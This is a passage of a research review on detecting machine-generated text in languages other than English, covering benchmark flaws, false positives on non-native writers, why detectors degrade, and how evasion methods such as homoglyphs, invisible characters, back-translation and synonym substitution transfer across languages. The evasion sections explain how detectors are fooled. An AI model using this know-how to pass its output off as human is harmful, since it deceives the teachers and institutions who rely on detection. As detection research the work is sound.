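The biggest weakness is the quality of the human texts. Ozaman, a native speaker, audited an early sample, then removed defective passages and added filters to clean the rest. But in a new sample of 52 human passages from the finished benchmark, only 33 were valid. Twelve were broken or cut off, five read like machine translation, and two were website boilerplate or partly Russian. Only six of the 13 student reports and essays in the sample were valid.

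Passages written before ChatGPT's release can't have come from ChatGPT, but older software may have translated some of them, so some "false positives" may be machine translations. This can't explain most of the false positives, though. Fakespot flagged nine of the 33 valid passages (27%) and TMR flagged 28 (85%), close to their rates on the full test set.

The audit also relied on a single annotator, who could see whether each passage was supposed to be human or machine text. When Ozaman had a language model repeat the early audit with the same instructions, the model agreed with the annotator on 79% of the 100 items. The model accepted 79% of the human passages, close to the annotator's 75%, but 90% of the machine passages, compared with the annotator's 67%.

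Calibration adds more uncertainty because the threshold for the fine-tuned detectors depends on the few highest-scoring passages among 391, none of which came from the educational websites. The 47.1% figure for KazLLM comes from 85 passages. Its 95% interval is 36% to 58% if the threshold is treated as fixed, but 5% to 80% if uncertainty in the threshold is included. The evidence that mDeBERTa catches KazLLM text less often than text from other models at this threshold is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any exact rate.

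The student texts were also essays published online, not coursework collected by a school. A university would need to test a detector on its own students' writing to learn how many students the detector would wrongly flag.

### People writing in a second language

A related dispute concerns people who write in a supported language that isn't their first. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones.

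Their explanation was that a limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, and so more like machine text. When they asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, the average false positive rate fell to 12%. When they asked it to simplify the American essays, their rate rose to 57%. Both results support the explanation, but ChatGPT's edits may have changed more than vocabulary. The samples were also small, and the two groups differed in age and in the kind of essay they wrote.

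*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 detectors on 41,743 American school essays, about a quarter of them by students still learning English. Most detectors were more likely to flag the learners' essays, but the effect was usually small after accounting for length, predictability and the students' backgrounds.

The predictability argument didn't hold in Czech, where Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, found that essays by non-native writers were less predictable than those by native schoolchildren. They suggest that grammatical errors, which make text harder to predict, outweighed the effect of a limited vocabulary because Czech has more complex word forms than English. None of their three detectors showed a systematic bias against non-native writers. However, the study had only 29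 essays by proficient non-native writers, mostly speakers of other Slavic languages.

One fine-tuned Czech detector, trained with added noise, treated native and non-native writers similarly but wrongly flagged many of both, including 33% of the larger group of non-native essays and 38% of the comparable native ones. The commercial detector flagged only 2% and 1%, respectively. But when Al Ali and colleagues ran it on the English essays from 2023, it flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The Czech result therefore doesn't show that the bias in English has disappeared.

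The choice of detector can matter more than the writer's first language. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote before ChatGPT, and the false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. They also compared each manuscript with a professionally edited version, which kept the author and content the same. Editing lowered one detector's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%, so polishing the English doesn't reliably prevent a false accusation.

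## Why does a detector get worse when the language changes?

Statistical detectors get worse mainly because their scoring model predicts the new language badly. Fine-tuned detectors get worse when the features they learned look different in the new language, or when all their scores shift relative to the threshold. A new language often comes with other changes, such as shorter texts or unfamiliar generators, which cause errors that are easy to mistake for effects of the language.

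### Scoring models that predict a language badly

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprise. The log-perplexity of a text is its average surprise:

log PPL = −(1/L) × Σᵢ log p₁(xᵢ)

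Here L is the number of tokens and p₁(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives the i-th token after the tokens before it.

Human text usually has a higher log-perplexity than machine text, but the topic matters too. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, use the example of a chatbot's text about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The text has high surprise for any model that doesn't have the prompt, so a detector based on perplexity alone would take it for human writing. Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by dividing the log-perplexity by the surprise to be expected at each position. It calculates the expected surprise, or log cross-perplexity, with the help of a second, closely related model:

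log X-PPL = −(1/L) × Σᵢ Σᵥ p₁(v) × log p₂(v)

B = log PPL / log X-PPL

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Human texts score about 1 on average, and the detector flags texts below 0.901. The capybara text scored 0.73.

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, make a similar comparison by subtraction:

d = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Here log p(x) is the log-probability of the text. The detector gets μ and σ by redrawing each token many times from the model's predictions, keeping the preceding text fixed, and taking the mean and standard deviation of the resulting log-probabilities. In the reported experiments, machine-generated texts scored around 3 and human texts around 0.

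Both formulas depend on the scoring model's ability to tell likely words from unlikely ones. Suppose there are four candidate words at every position. A generator picks the most likely word 80% of the time and a person picks it 70% of the time. Both choose evenly among the other three words the rest of the time. For simplicity, assume both Binoculars models make the same predictions.

| | Good scoring model | Poor scoring model |
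|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the four words | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.25 each |
| Expected surprise | 0.94 | 1.39 |
| Average surprise, machine text | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| Average surprise, human text | 0.94 | 1.39 |
| Binoculars score, machine text | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Binoculars score, human text | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If a detector's model is so poor that it gives every word the same probability, every word is equally surprising, and the numerator of Fast-DetectGPT is zero for both human and generated text. Real models are rarely this uninformative, but one that gives high probability to the wrong words has much the same problem, because the words a generator tends to produce are no longer less surprising than the words a person picks.

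In this example, the poor model's Binoculars score of 1.00 is above the threshold, so the detector labels machine text as human. Hans and colleagues found this pattern in Arabic, Bulgarian, Russian and Urdu, where Binoculars rarely flagged human text but missed much of the machine text. They attributed the misses to Falcon, the scoring model, which wrote these languages poorly.

*Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) reports the same result for news articles in 18 languages. Binoculars missed 0.3% of English machine texts, 24% of Spanish, 51% of Chinese and 76% of German ones. It missed every machine text in seven languages, including Arabic, Russian and Czech, but flagged at most 1.3% of human texts in any language. These error rates are for a set threshold, so they don't show whether Binoculars still gave machine text lower scores than human text in those languages.

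The Kazakh study separates ranking from threshold, because Ozaman ran the same formulas with different scoring models and reported AUROC. These are the scores on text from the four training generators:

| Scoring model | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | Log-likelihood alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.931 | 0.761 | 0.770 |
| mGPT-1.3B | 0.731 | 0.808 | 0.782 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.664 | 0.814 | 0.637 |
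| Qwen3-4B | 0.509 | 0.475 | 0.681 |

Binoculars is the best detector in the table with Gemma and no better than guessing with Qwen3. The difference may not be entirely due to Kazakh, since Gemma shares its technology with Gemini, and two Gemini models wrote most of these machine texts. Log-likelihood alone still reached 0.681 with Qwen3, so Qwen3's probabilities contained some information about authorship that the Binoculars ratio lost.

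A cleaner comparison uses mGPT, a small multilingual model, before and after further training on Kazakh, with the same architecture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Ozaman reports that this training raised the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.808 to 0.849, so more training in the language does help, but the gain was modest. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector still caught only about 10% of machine text, and its AUROC on generators outside the training set fell from 0.858 to 0.832.

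Results for Vietnamese are more encouraging. *VietBinoculars* (Nguyen and Akilesh, 2025) replaces Falcon with a pair of models built for Vietnamese and uses new thresholds. It reports accuracy and AUROC above 99% on several datasets, better than the original Binoculars. The new thresholds can't explain the higher AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on which threshold is chosen.

### Words that break into more pieces

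Developers usually build a tokenizer from the same text they use to train the model, so common English words get their own tokens while words in rarer languages break into several pieces. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) tested an existing tokenizer on eight Indian languages and found an average of 2.1 tokens per word in Hindi and 5.0 in Malayalam.

Take the sentence "The children went to school yesterday", which is "Балалар кеше мектепке барды" in Kazakh. An English-centered tokenizer might use six tokens for the six English words and nine for the four Kazakh ones. "Мектепке" ("to school") might become мек + теп + ке. Suppose that "school" and "мектепке" each have a probability of about 0.10 in context:

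| | Token probabilities | Total surprise | Surprise per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "school" | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| "мектепке", good model | 0.12, 0.95, 0.88 | 2.30 | 0.77 |
| "мектепке", poor model | 0.12, 0.40, 0.50 | 3.73 | 1.24 |

A good model predicts the Kazakh word as well as the English one, but the Kazakh word's surprise per token is only a third as high because its last two tokens are nearly certain given the first. A detector with a perplexity threshold chosen on English could therefore mistake human-written Kazakh for machine text. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) notes more generally that perplexities from different tokenizers aren't comparable, since each averages over different units. Binoculars partly corrects for the lower surprise per token because the expected surprise it divides by falls too.

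The poor model adds 1.43 to the total surprise just for completing the word, whether a person or a machine chose it. Many such errors make the scores noisier.

Splitting also reduces how much text a detector uses. Ozaman's statistical detectors scored only the first 512 tokens of each passage. At the rates above, 512 tokens would cover about 250 words of Hindi but only about 100 of Malayalam.

It's unclear how much of the loss comes from tokenization. La Cava and Tagarelli blame it for the failures of Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, but they didn't test it separately. Their own detector, which compares a text's perplexity before and after shuffling its sentences, missed only 8.7% of machine texts on average. It used GPT-Neo, a model trained mainly on English, and worked from the same fragmented tokens. Unlike Binoculars, though, it fits its decision rule to labelled human and machine texts,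 which may explain part of its advantage.

Research on language models in general suggests that how much a tokenizer splits words matters less than the model's training. *TokEval* (2026) found that more splitting goes with slightly worse text prediction in languages the model was trained on. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), the model whose tokenizer split words least was the worst of three at predicting the text. The mGPT result is consistent with this, since its AUROC rose with no change to the tokenizer.

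### How a fine-tuned detector carries over to a new language

A fine-tuned detector such as XLM-R first converts a text into a list of numbers, h. The layer added during fine-tuning multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

The base model uses the same vocabulary and parameters for all its languages, so similar texts in different languages tend to get similar lists of numbers. If machine text differs from human text in the same way in Spanish as in English, the weights learned on English will also work on Spanish.

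This can go wrong in two ways. The new language may change h in a way that raises or lowers every score by about the same amount, so the ranking survives but the threshold is in the wrong place. Or the difference between human and machine text may involve other numbers in h, ones to which the English-trained detector gives little weight, so the ranking itself gets worse. A hypothetical detector with a threshold of 0 illustrates both:

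| Situation | Average human score | Average machine score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training language | −2 | 2 | Mostly correct |
| All scores rise by 3 | 1 | 5 | Flags nearly everyone |
| All scores fall by 3 | −5 | −1 | Misses most machine text |
| The difference disappears | 0 | 0 | No better than guessing |

A user can correct a shift in either direction by using texts in the new language to choose a new threshold, but no threshold helps in the last case.

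A new alphabet can make a detector's threshold wrong or its scores unreliable, and both failures appeared in one Kazakh experiment. Kazakhstan is moving from Cyrillic to a Latin-based alphabet, so Ozaman converted 503 human and 398 machine passages to the new alphabet and ran detectors trained on Cyrillic. XLM-R still usually scored machine text above human text (AUROC 0.875), but it flagged none of the machine text at its calibrated threshold. mDeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.384, worse than guessing. A new threshold could recover some of XLM-R's accuracy but would not help mDeBERTa.

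How well a detector works across languages depends heavily on which languages its base model was trained on. In 2023 experiments by Macko and colleagues, the best detectors built on the multilingual models XLM-R and mDeBERTa had an AUROC of about 0.96 across 11 languages. Detectors built on RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are mainly English models, reached 0.86 and 0.79, even though all four detectors were trained on the same English, Spanish and Russian texts.

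XLM-R ranked texts slightly better than mDeBERTa in that study, but at the default threshold it wrongly flagged 42% of human texts, compared with 26% for mDeBERTa. The change of language doesn't explain all of these false positives, because the training data had about eight machine texts for each human one, and that imbalance alone pushes a detector towards the machine label.

Research on a related problem suggests that a loss of ranking can occur even when the base model has the necessary information. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) studied detectors that use a language model's internal states to detect its factual errors. Detectors trained on English did worse in German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, but those trained on all five languages together came close to detectors trained on each language separately. The internal states must have held useful signals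 in every language, and the English-trained detectors were using the wrong ones.

### Shortcuts in the training data

A detector can also learn differences that have little to do with how machines write, such as the shorter length of the Kazakh machine texts. When Ozaman shortened half of the human training passages to typical machine lengths and added short excerpts of both human and machine text, the false positive rate on 50-word human excerpts fell from 26.9% to 13.2% at the default threshold. This is good evidence that length caused some of the false positives, though clearly not all of them.

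Genre had a similar effect. Most human passages contained digits and most machine passages didn't. At its calibrated threshold, mDeBERTa flagged 2.4% of human passages without digits and 0.6% of those with digits. Nearly half of the passages without digits were student texts, so treating a lack of digits as a sign of machine writing could matter in schools.

A detector can learn shortcuts that work for only one generator. For example, gpt-oss-120b put a non-breaking hyphen in 42% of its Kazakh outputs, while almost no human passage contained one. A detector trained on the raw text could have scored well by finding the hyphen, without learning anything useful about other generators or languages. Ozaman standardized such characters in both human and AI text before training.

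If a detector relies on text length, genre or formatting, differences in those features between datasets can look like an effect of language. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) found that when English detectors do worse on new kinds of English text, the drop correlates with changes in surface features such as sentence length. This correlation doesn't show that those changes cause the drop.

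### Locally built generators

At its calibrated threshold, mDeBERTa missed much of the text from KazLLM and Sherkala, the two models adapted for Kazakh. Unfamiliarity with these generators isn't enough to explain the misses. When Ozaman left each of the four global generators out of the training data in turn, a version of the detector still caught at least 94% of the omitted generator's text.

Much of the loss depends on the threshold. At the default threshold of 0.5, the same detector caught about 86% of KazLLM's passages and 85% of Sherkala's. Many of these passages therefore scored between 0.5 and the stricter threshold that keeps false positives near 1%.

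The settings used to run the two models are another possible cause. Ozaman applied a mild repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) found that such penalties can cause Binoculars to misclassify machine text as human. But in the Kazakh study, Binoculars detected 51% of KazLLM's passages and 75% of Sherkala's, compared with 50% of those from the global training generators. The penalty didn't stop Binoculars from detecting this text, though it may still have affected mDeBERTa. Comparing a Kazakh-adapted model with its unadapted Llama base under the same settings would show whether the adaptation matters.

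### What predicts the loss?

Relatedness between languages predicts some successful transfers, such as Russian to Ukrainian, but not others. Macko and colleagues also measured how closely detectors' scores in one language tracked their scores in another. The correlation was 0.86 between Russian and Ukrainian but only 0.37 between Russian and Czech, which are also related. It was 0.74 between Russian and Arabic, which are unrelated and have different alphabets. The researchers suggest that base models treat Latin and non-Latin scripts differently.

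The Kazakh alphabet experiment is better evidence about script because the language stayed the same. However, the new alphabet is also rare in the text used to train language models. The experiment therefore shows that unfamiliar spelling can ruin a detector, but not that switching between two scripts that are both common in that text would do the same.

The amount of pretraining data is the explanation with the clearest mechanism, especially for statistical detectors, but it doesn't predict the losses precisely either. According to *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (2025), Falcon's training text was mostly English, German, Spanish and French, yet Binoculars with its usual Falcon models missed more machine text in German than in Chinese. The best fine-tuned detector in *Increasing the Robustness of the Fine-tuned Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detectors*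 (2025) had its lowest AUROC across 22 languages on Scottish Gaelic (0.92), but it reached 0.99 on Irish, which also has relatively little text online.

Wu and colleagues found no clear link between a language's complexity and a detector's accuracy when the training data includes that language. Their detectors' best and worst average scores were both on languages they class as highly complex, Arabic and Russian.

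Among unseen languages, losses were larger on the complex ones, about 17% for statistical detectors and far less for mDeBERTa. But the three languages classed as most complex (Arabic, Chinese and Russian) are also the only three in the benchmark that don't use the Latin alphabet, so the results can't separate the effect of complexity from that of script.

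## Do evasion methods built for English work in other languages?

Some evasion methods built for English work in other languages, though usually less well. In the main study of this question, homoglyphs and back-translation kept roughly three quarters of their English success rate across ten other languages, while an English synonym dictionary kept about a tenth. Two paraphrasers built only for English evaded detectors more often in other languages than in English, but often by producing text no reader would accept.

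### The first multilingual test

Before 2024, researchers tested obfuscation in one language at a time, usually English and occasionally Chinese or Russian. Macko and colleagues then tested ten obfuscation methods on their 2023 dataset, which contains about 8,000 human-written and 66,000 machine-generated news texts in 11 languages.

The ten methods cover most of what a person could download for free at the time:

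- Two translation programs did the back-translation. They went through Spanish for English texts and through English for all others.
- Two paraphrasers were English-only. One rewrites each sentence separately and the other works on whole paragraphs.
- A chat model got a one-line request to paraphrase the text in its own language.
- Two programs inserted homoglyphs, and one of them also added invisible characters.
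- One program replaced words using an English synonym dictionary.
- Another replaced words with the help of a multilingual language model.
- The last edited short sequences in the text, guided by a classifier of its own.

The researchers used each method as released, switching to a multilingual model or tokenizer where they could. They applied each method once per text, never combined methods, and avoided paid services. Someone who combines methods or corrects the output by hand might evade detection more often than these results suggest.

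Of the 37 detectors, 20 were versions of five multilingual base models, each version fine-tuned on English, Spanish, Russian or all three. Another seven were ready-made and ten were statistical. None had been trained on edited text when the researchers measured the success rates below.

| Type of method | English | Ten other languages | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs (two methods) | 67% | 48% | 50% |
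| English-only paraphrasers (two methods) | 17% | 28% | 27% |
| Back-translation (two methods) | 26% | 20% | 21% |
| Word replacement with a multilingual model | 30% | 16% | 17% |
| Paraphrasing by a chat model | 13% | 9% | 10% |
| Word replacement with an English dictionary | 41% | 4% | 7% |
| Edits to short sequences | 11% | 3% | 3% |

The English-only paraphrasers are the only type of evasion method that did better outside English. Excluding them, the average success rate is 35% in English and 21% in the other languages.

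### How the selection rules affect the result

These averages leave out many of the detectors. For each language, Macko and colleagues counted only detectors with an AUROC above 0.8 on unedited text, which left 27 for English but only 12 for Chinese.

The rule also changes which kinds of detector are averaged. The English average includes seven statistical and four ready-made detectors, but all 13 detectors in the Arabic average are fine-tuned. An edit that mainly fools statistical detectors will therefore look weaker in Arabic, even if it would fool a good Arabic statistical detector equally well.

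The averages also cover only GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, three of the eight generators. By automatic measures, their articles were the most similar to the human ones. Some of the other generators had trouble with the task before anyone edited their output. For example, about 14% of the texts from one Llama model seemed to be in the wrong language.

Finally, the researchers gave each detector a balanced threshold for each language. They chose it using the test data, which they acknowledge no real user could do, so that they could compare the attacks without penalizing detectors for badly placed thresholds. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing methods, but they don't predict what would happen at a school that keeps false positives near 1%.

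When the researchers set the thresholds on a tenth of the unedited test data, average success over all ten methods was 28% in English and 20% in other languages, compared with 32% and 23% in the main analysis. When they included all 37 detectors and all eight generators, the averages were nearly equal, at 29% and 27%. So the conclusion that evasion is easier in English depends on excluding weak detectors.

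### What "usable" means

The study's main result is that all ten methods are usable in all 11 languages, because each got at least some detected texts past detectors in every language. That standard is so low that the English dictionary meets it in Ukrainian with a success rate of 0.1%. Almost any change to a text moves its detector score a little, which is enough to push a few borderline texts below the threshold.

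Macko and colleagues also report that only about 12% of cases reached a success rate of 50%, and they question the practical value of most of the methods. A case is one method in one language, and 13 of the 110 reached 50%. Eleven of those were homoglyph attacks. The other two were the sentence-by-sentence English paraphraser on Catalan and Portuguese, a method the researchers later rejected because of the quality of its output.

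Apart from homoglyphs, no method that passed the quality check got even half of the detected texts past the detectors in any language. Among these methods, the highest rate outside English was 33%, for back-translation in Catalan.

An average across detectors can hide a large risk for someone who relies on one of them. An average success rate of 20% could mean that an edit always fools one detector in five, or that it fools every detector a fifth of the time. The strength of the edit also matters. When the researchers replaced fewer letters with homoglyphs, success in English fell from 73% to zero against one statistical detector, but only from 99% to 98% against one ready-made detector.

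### Replacing words with an English dictionary

The synonym dictionary shows the clearest failure to transfer. It succeeded 41% of the time in English, but 7% to 9% in Portuguese, Spanish, Dutch and Catalan, 3% in German and 2% in Czech. The rate was 1% in Chinese and about 0.5% or less in Arabic, Russian and Ukrainian.

This is probably because the program can only replace words in its English dictionary, and a Ukrainian news article contains very few English words. Languages that use the Latin alphabet have some words that happen to be spelled like English ones. In Spanish, "son" means "they are", but the program might replace it with a word for a male child. Some of the small effect in Spanish could therefore come from errors like this rather than from synonyms, although the study's raters saw no obvious damage in a small sample.

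The different mix of detectors can't explain the gap. With all 37 detectors included for every language, the dictionary succeeded 33% of the time in English, 5% in Arabic and 3% in Ukrainian.

In English, the dictionary mostly affected statistical detectors, which measure predictability. Their average AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.44, while that of the fine-tuned detectors fell from 0.88 to 0.83. In Czech, the statistical detectors' average fell only from 0.70 to 0.69, although it had room to fall further.

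The other word-replacement method used a multilingual language model, and it did about as well in Dutch and German (31% each) as in English (30%). But it reached only 10% in Russian, 4% in Ukrainian and under 1% in Arabic and Chinese. A multilingual model is evidently not enough to make a word-replacement program work in every language, though the study doesn't establish which part of the program failed.

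### Paraphrasers that damaged the text

The sentence-by-sentence English paraphraser succeeded 59% of the time in Portuguese and 19% in English. The paragraph paraphraser succeeded 30% of the time in Chinese and 16% in English. Taken at face value, these rates mean that the programs work better in languages they weren't built for.

The edited texts suggest another explanation. According to an automatic language check, the sentence paraphraser switched the language of 28% of its texts, and the paragraph paraphraser did so for an even larger share. After the researchers removed repeated characters, the sentence paraphraser's output was on average only 56% as long as the original. They suspect it often failed to write anything meaningful.

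One of the study's examples is a Spanish news story about two French soldiers still in hospital in Albacete after an accident. The paragraph paraphraser returned English text about an Italian defense minister visiting the wounded.

Macko and colleagues point out that language switching can't fully explain the paraphrasers' success. The paragraph paraphraser switched the language almost twice as often as the sentence paraphraser, but its average success rate was only a little over half as high.

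Damaging a text doesn't reliably hide it either. The human raters judged every Ukrainian text they sampled from the sentence paraphraser unusable, yet this method evaded detection only 5% of the time in Ukrainian. Paraphrasing made these texts easier for the fine-tuned detectors to separate from human ones, raising their average AUROC from 0.87 to 0.91. One possible reason is that some generators in their training data also produced broken text, so the detectors may have learned to treat it as a sign of machine writing.

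### What the human check measured

Three of the researchers rated ten edited texts for each method in each language, 1,100 in total. A text scored −1 if it was unusable, for example because it was in the wrong language or consisted of repeated characters. It scored 0 if it was obviously damaged but still readable, and 1 if it had no obvious damage. All three raters agreed on 65% of the texts, and at least two agreed on 99%.

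The sentence paraphraser averaged 0.8 in English, between 0.2 and 0.5 in the other Latin-alphabet languages, and −1 in Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Ukrainian. The paragraph paraphraser averaged 0.5 in English but −1 in German, Chinese, Russian and Ukrainian. The researchers dropped both from their later experiments. Back-translation did much better, averaging between 0.5 and 1 in every language, and the chat model averaged between 0.6 and 1.

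A high rating doesn't mean that the text kept its meaning, since the raters only looked for obvious damage. In the opening of the story about the soldiers, one of the translation programs changed two living soldiers to "Los muertos dos soldados franceses" ("the dead two French soldiers"). The Spanish is also ungrammatical, but the text received the top rating. So did the sentence paraphraser's version, which was mostly in Spanish but began with the English words "The hospital". A larger study would have needed proficient raters in 11 languages, which the researchers considered infeasible.

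The check also can't show how many texts were both undetected and readable. The raters mostly looked at edited human articles, to avoid blaming an editing method for a generator's mistakes, while the success rates come from edited machine texts. If 60 of 100 edited texts evade a detector and 50 of the 100 are readable, anywhere from 10 to 50 could be both.

Some evidence suggests that the success rates include texts that had changed too much. When the researchers kept only edited texts that stayed close to the originals in length, wording and meaning, the detectors did slightly better than on the full set.

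### What should count as transfer?

Testing whether an evasion method works in a new language requires checking the rewritten text as well as the detector score. For Portuguese, a reasonable test would start with machine-written Portuguese text that a working detector flags. The method should turn it into Portuguese text that a native reader would accept as saying the same thing and that the detector no longer flags. If the method does this about as often as it does in English, it has transferred.

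By this standard, the two English-only paraphrasers fail because of how they change the text, and the English dictionary fails because it hardly changes anything. Homoglyphs evade detection in most of the languages, but the more successful of the two homoglyph methods visibly damaged most texts at the strength used in the main test.

Back-translation comes closest to working across languages. Its success rate was 26% in English and 20% in the other languages, and its output was usually readable, although the example of the soldiers shows why someone should also check the meaning. Paraphrasing by a chat model produced readable text in every language but rarely evaded detection in any of them. It replaces one machine-written text with another, and in English it even raised the fine-tuned detectors' average AUROC from 0.88 to 0.92.

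The answer also depends on whether the question is about a program or the technique behind it. The English dictionary is useless on Ukrainian, but a Ukrainian dictionary might work well. Macko and colleagues didn't test dictionaries built for other languages. Their study is now mainly of historical interest because the machine texts date from 2023, the strongest generator was GPT-4, and the detectors didn't include Binoculars or Fast-DetectGPT.

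### Synonyms from the language itself

In the more recent *IndicDetect*, Devalla, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested word replacement with synonym lists suited to Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. They compiled the lists with the help of a language model, starting from words that were common in their data, and used them to replace words in texts by GPT-4.1, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. The detectors had been trained, or had their thresholds set, only on unedited text.

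| Detector and measure | Hindi | Telugu | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, AUROC | 0.76 → 0.15 | 0.85 → 0.60 | 0.80 → 0.36 |
| Binoculars, AUROC | 0.76 → 0.21 | 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.90 → 0.50 |
| Fine-tuned XLM-R (large), AUROC | 1.00 → 0.98 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned XLM-R (large), F1 | 0.96 → 0.20 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.94 → 0.83 |

Word replacement can work outside English. In Hindi, these two statistical detectors usually rated edited machine texts as more human than real human texts, presumably because the scoring model assigned low probabilities to the substituted words.

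XLM-R failed differently. It still scored nearly all edited Hindi texts as more machine-like than the human ones, but most of the edited texts now scored below its threshold. Devalla and colleagues label their F1 scores as macro-averages, but some are exactly 0 for detectors that must have classified some texts correctly, so the reported scores are probably F1 on the machine class alone. If so, XLM-R's F1 of 0.20 means it caught only about one edited text in nine, assuming few false positives. A lower threshold could catch many of the others.

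It isn't clear why Hindi was so much more vulnerable than Telugu. Two other edits in the same study, which replaced words with spelling variants or misspellings from a list, also cut XLM-R's F1 in Hindi to between 0.20 and 0.22, while in Telugu it stayed at 0.87 or higher. The cause may therefore be how the lists work in each language, rather than anything specific to synonyms. For instance, Telugu and Tamil words often carry several endings, so a program that searches for whole words from a list might find fewer matches. The study didn't test this explanation.

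The edited Hindi texts may also have lost some of their meaning, because the program picks replacements at random, regardless of context. Its Hindi list includes "संशोधन" ("amendment") as a substitute for "परिवर्तन" ("change"), so "climate change" could become "climate amendment".

Agrahari, Kumar and Singh (2026), in *TRIDENT and SHAKTI*, addressed this weakness by having a language model choose Hindi synonyms that fit the context. They tested the edits only on their own detector, which back-translates a text and labels it as machine-written if the result is very similar to the original. The best version of the detector was 84% to 89% accurate on unedited texts, depending on the genre, and 72% accurate after the synonym edits. Its accuracy fell much less than XLM-R's did, but both the edits and the detector differed, so the comparison can't show whether synonyms that fit the context are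 less effective at evasion.

### Newer benchmarks and commercial humanizers

Recent multilingual benchmarks suggest that the type of edit affects detection more than the language does. Wu and colleagues tested eight kinds of edit in eight languages. Their detectors' average F1 ranged from 0.39 for one kind of paraphrasing to 0.58 for back-translation. Across languages, it ranged only from 0.41 in Russian to 0.47 in Chinese.

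These averages probably understate the differences between languages, because many of the detectors were already weak on unedited text. The published figures also aren't fully consistent, since the averages for all eight languages are lower than the averages for both broad groups of edits (0.50 and 0.54). Results varied more between edits in Chinese and Arabic than in the Indo-European languages, so similar averages don't mean the same edits work equally well in every language.

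Many studies still don't test evasion methods across languages. La Cava and Tagarelli tested their detector on 11 attacks and in 18 languages, but in separate experiments, so their results can't show whether an attack works differently in, say, Greek. Macko and Kopal did test attacks in seven Central European languages, but they used only two kinds of edit, homoglyphs and paraphrasing.

The largest gap in the research concerns humanizers, services that rewrite machine text to get it past detectors. *Triospect* (2026) lists 16 of them and uses three to build a benchmark. But as of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a commercial humanizer in a language other than English, though such a test could have gone unnoticed.

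Humanizers don't always work, even when the language stays the same. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a small language model rewrote ChatGPT's answers to questions from two datasets. A light rewrite made the answers easier to detect, apparently because the small model added patterns of its own. After a heavier second round, the detection rate of the most affected detector fell from 99.5% to 67.5%.

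Either result is plausible in other languages. A humanizer that relies on English word lists or an English-only paraphraser could damage non-English text as badly as the programs from the 2024 study did. One built on a current multilingual model would probably write fluent Portuguese, but fluent text can still contain false statements. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) audits humanizers for factual accuracy as well as detection, and a test in other languages would need to check both, with native speakers as judges.

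## Why do character-level attacks depend on the writing system?

Swapping characters for look-alikes, called homoglyphs, works only if the writing system has them. In the 2024 study by Macko and colleagues, this attack got 77% of previously detected English texts past the detectors, but only 11% of Chinese ones. Among languages with alphabets, the choice of detector seems to matter about as much as the script. Cleaning up the characters before running the detector undoes most of the attack, but a cleaning program built for English can damage text in other languages.

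### Why identical-looking text gets a different score

A homoglyph has a different code from the letter it replaces in Unicode, the standard that computers use to store characters, so it changes how a tokenizer splits a word. Suppose a tokenizer has a single token for "school". If someone replaces both o's with Cyrillic ones, the word no longer matches that token, and the tokenizer might split it into "sch", "о", "о" and "l". Invisible characters can break up words in the same way without replacing any letters.

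The attack began in English. *Attacking Neural Text Detectors* (Wolff and Wolff, 2020) used homoglyphs to cut one detector's true positive rate from 97% to 0.3%. *SilverSpeak* (Creo and Pudasaini, 2024) then attacked seven detectors, and the average correlation between their predictions and the correct labels fell from 0.64 to −0.01, where 0 is no better than guessing.

Creo and Pudasaini also examined why the attack works. In one example, changing a tenth of the characters altered roughly 70% of the tokens. Words that mix alphabets are rare in language models' training data, so the new tokens have low probabilities, and a statistical detector usually classifies the text as human. For a fine-tuned detector, they plotted the numbers the model uses to represent each text. Unedited human and machine texts formed two separate groups, while the edited texts formed a third group that mixed human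 and machine texts. The detector's last layer had not been trained to separate texts in that region.

Invisible characters can also make human text look machine-written to a detector. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) inserted them into both human-written and machine-written English texts. A simple log-likelihood detector with its threshold set for 1% false positives then flagged 98% of the human texts. Perhaps the same invisible character appeared so often that the scoring model came to assign it a high probability, which would make the whole text look predictable.

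Adding invisible characters only to the machine texts can make a detector appear more accurate. This raised the log-likelihood detector's AUROC from 0.75 to nearly 1, but when the human texts also contained them, the AUROC was 0.58. The near-perfect score came from detecting the invisible characters, which can also get into a person's writing through formatting or copying.

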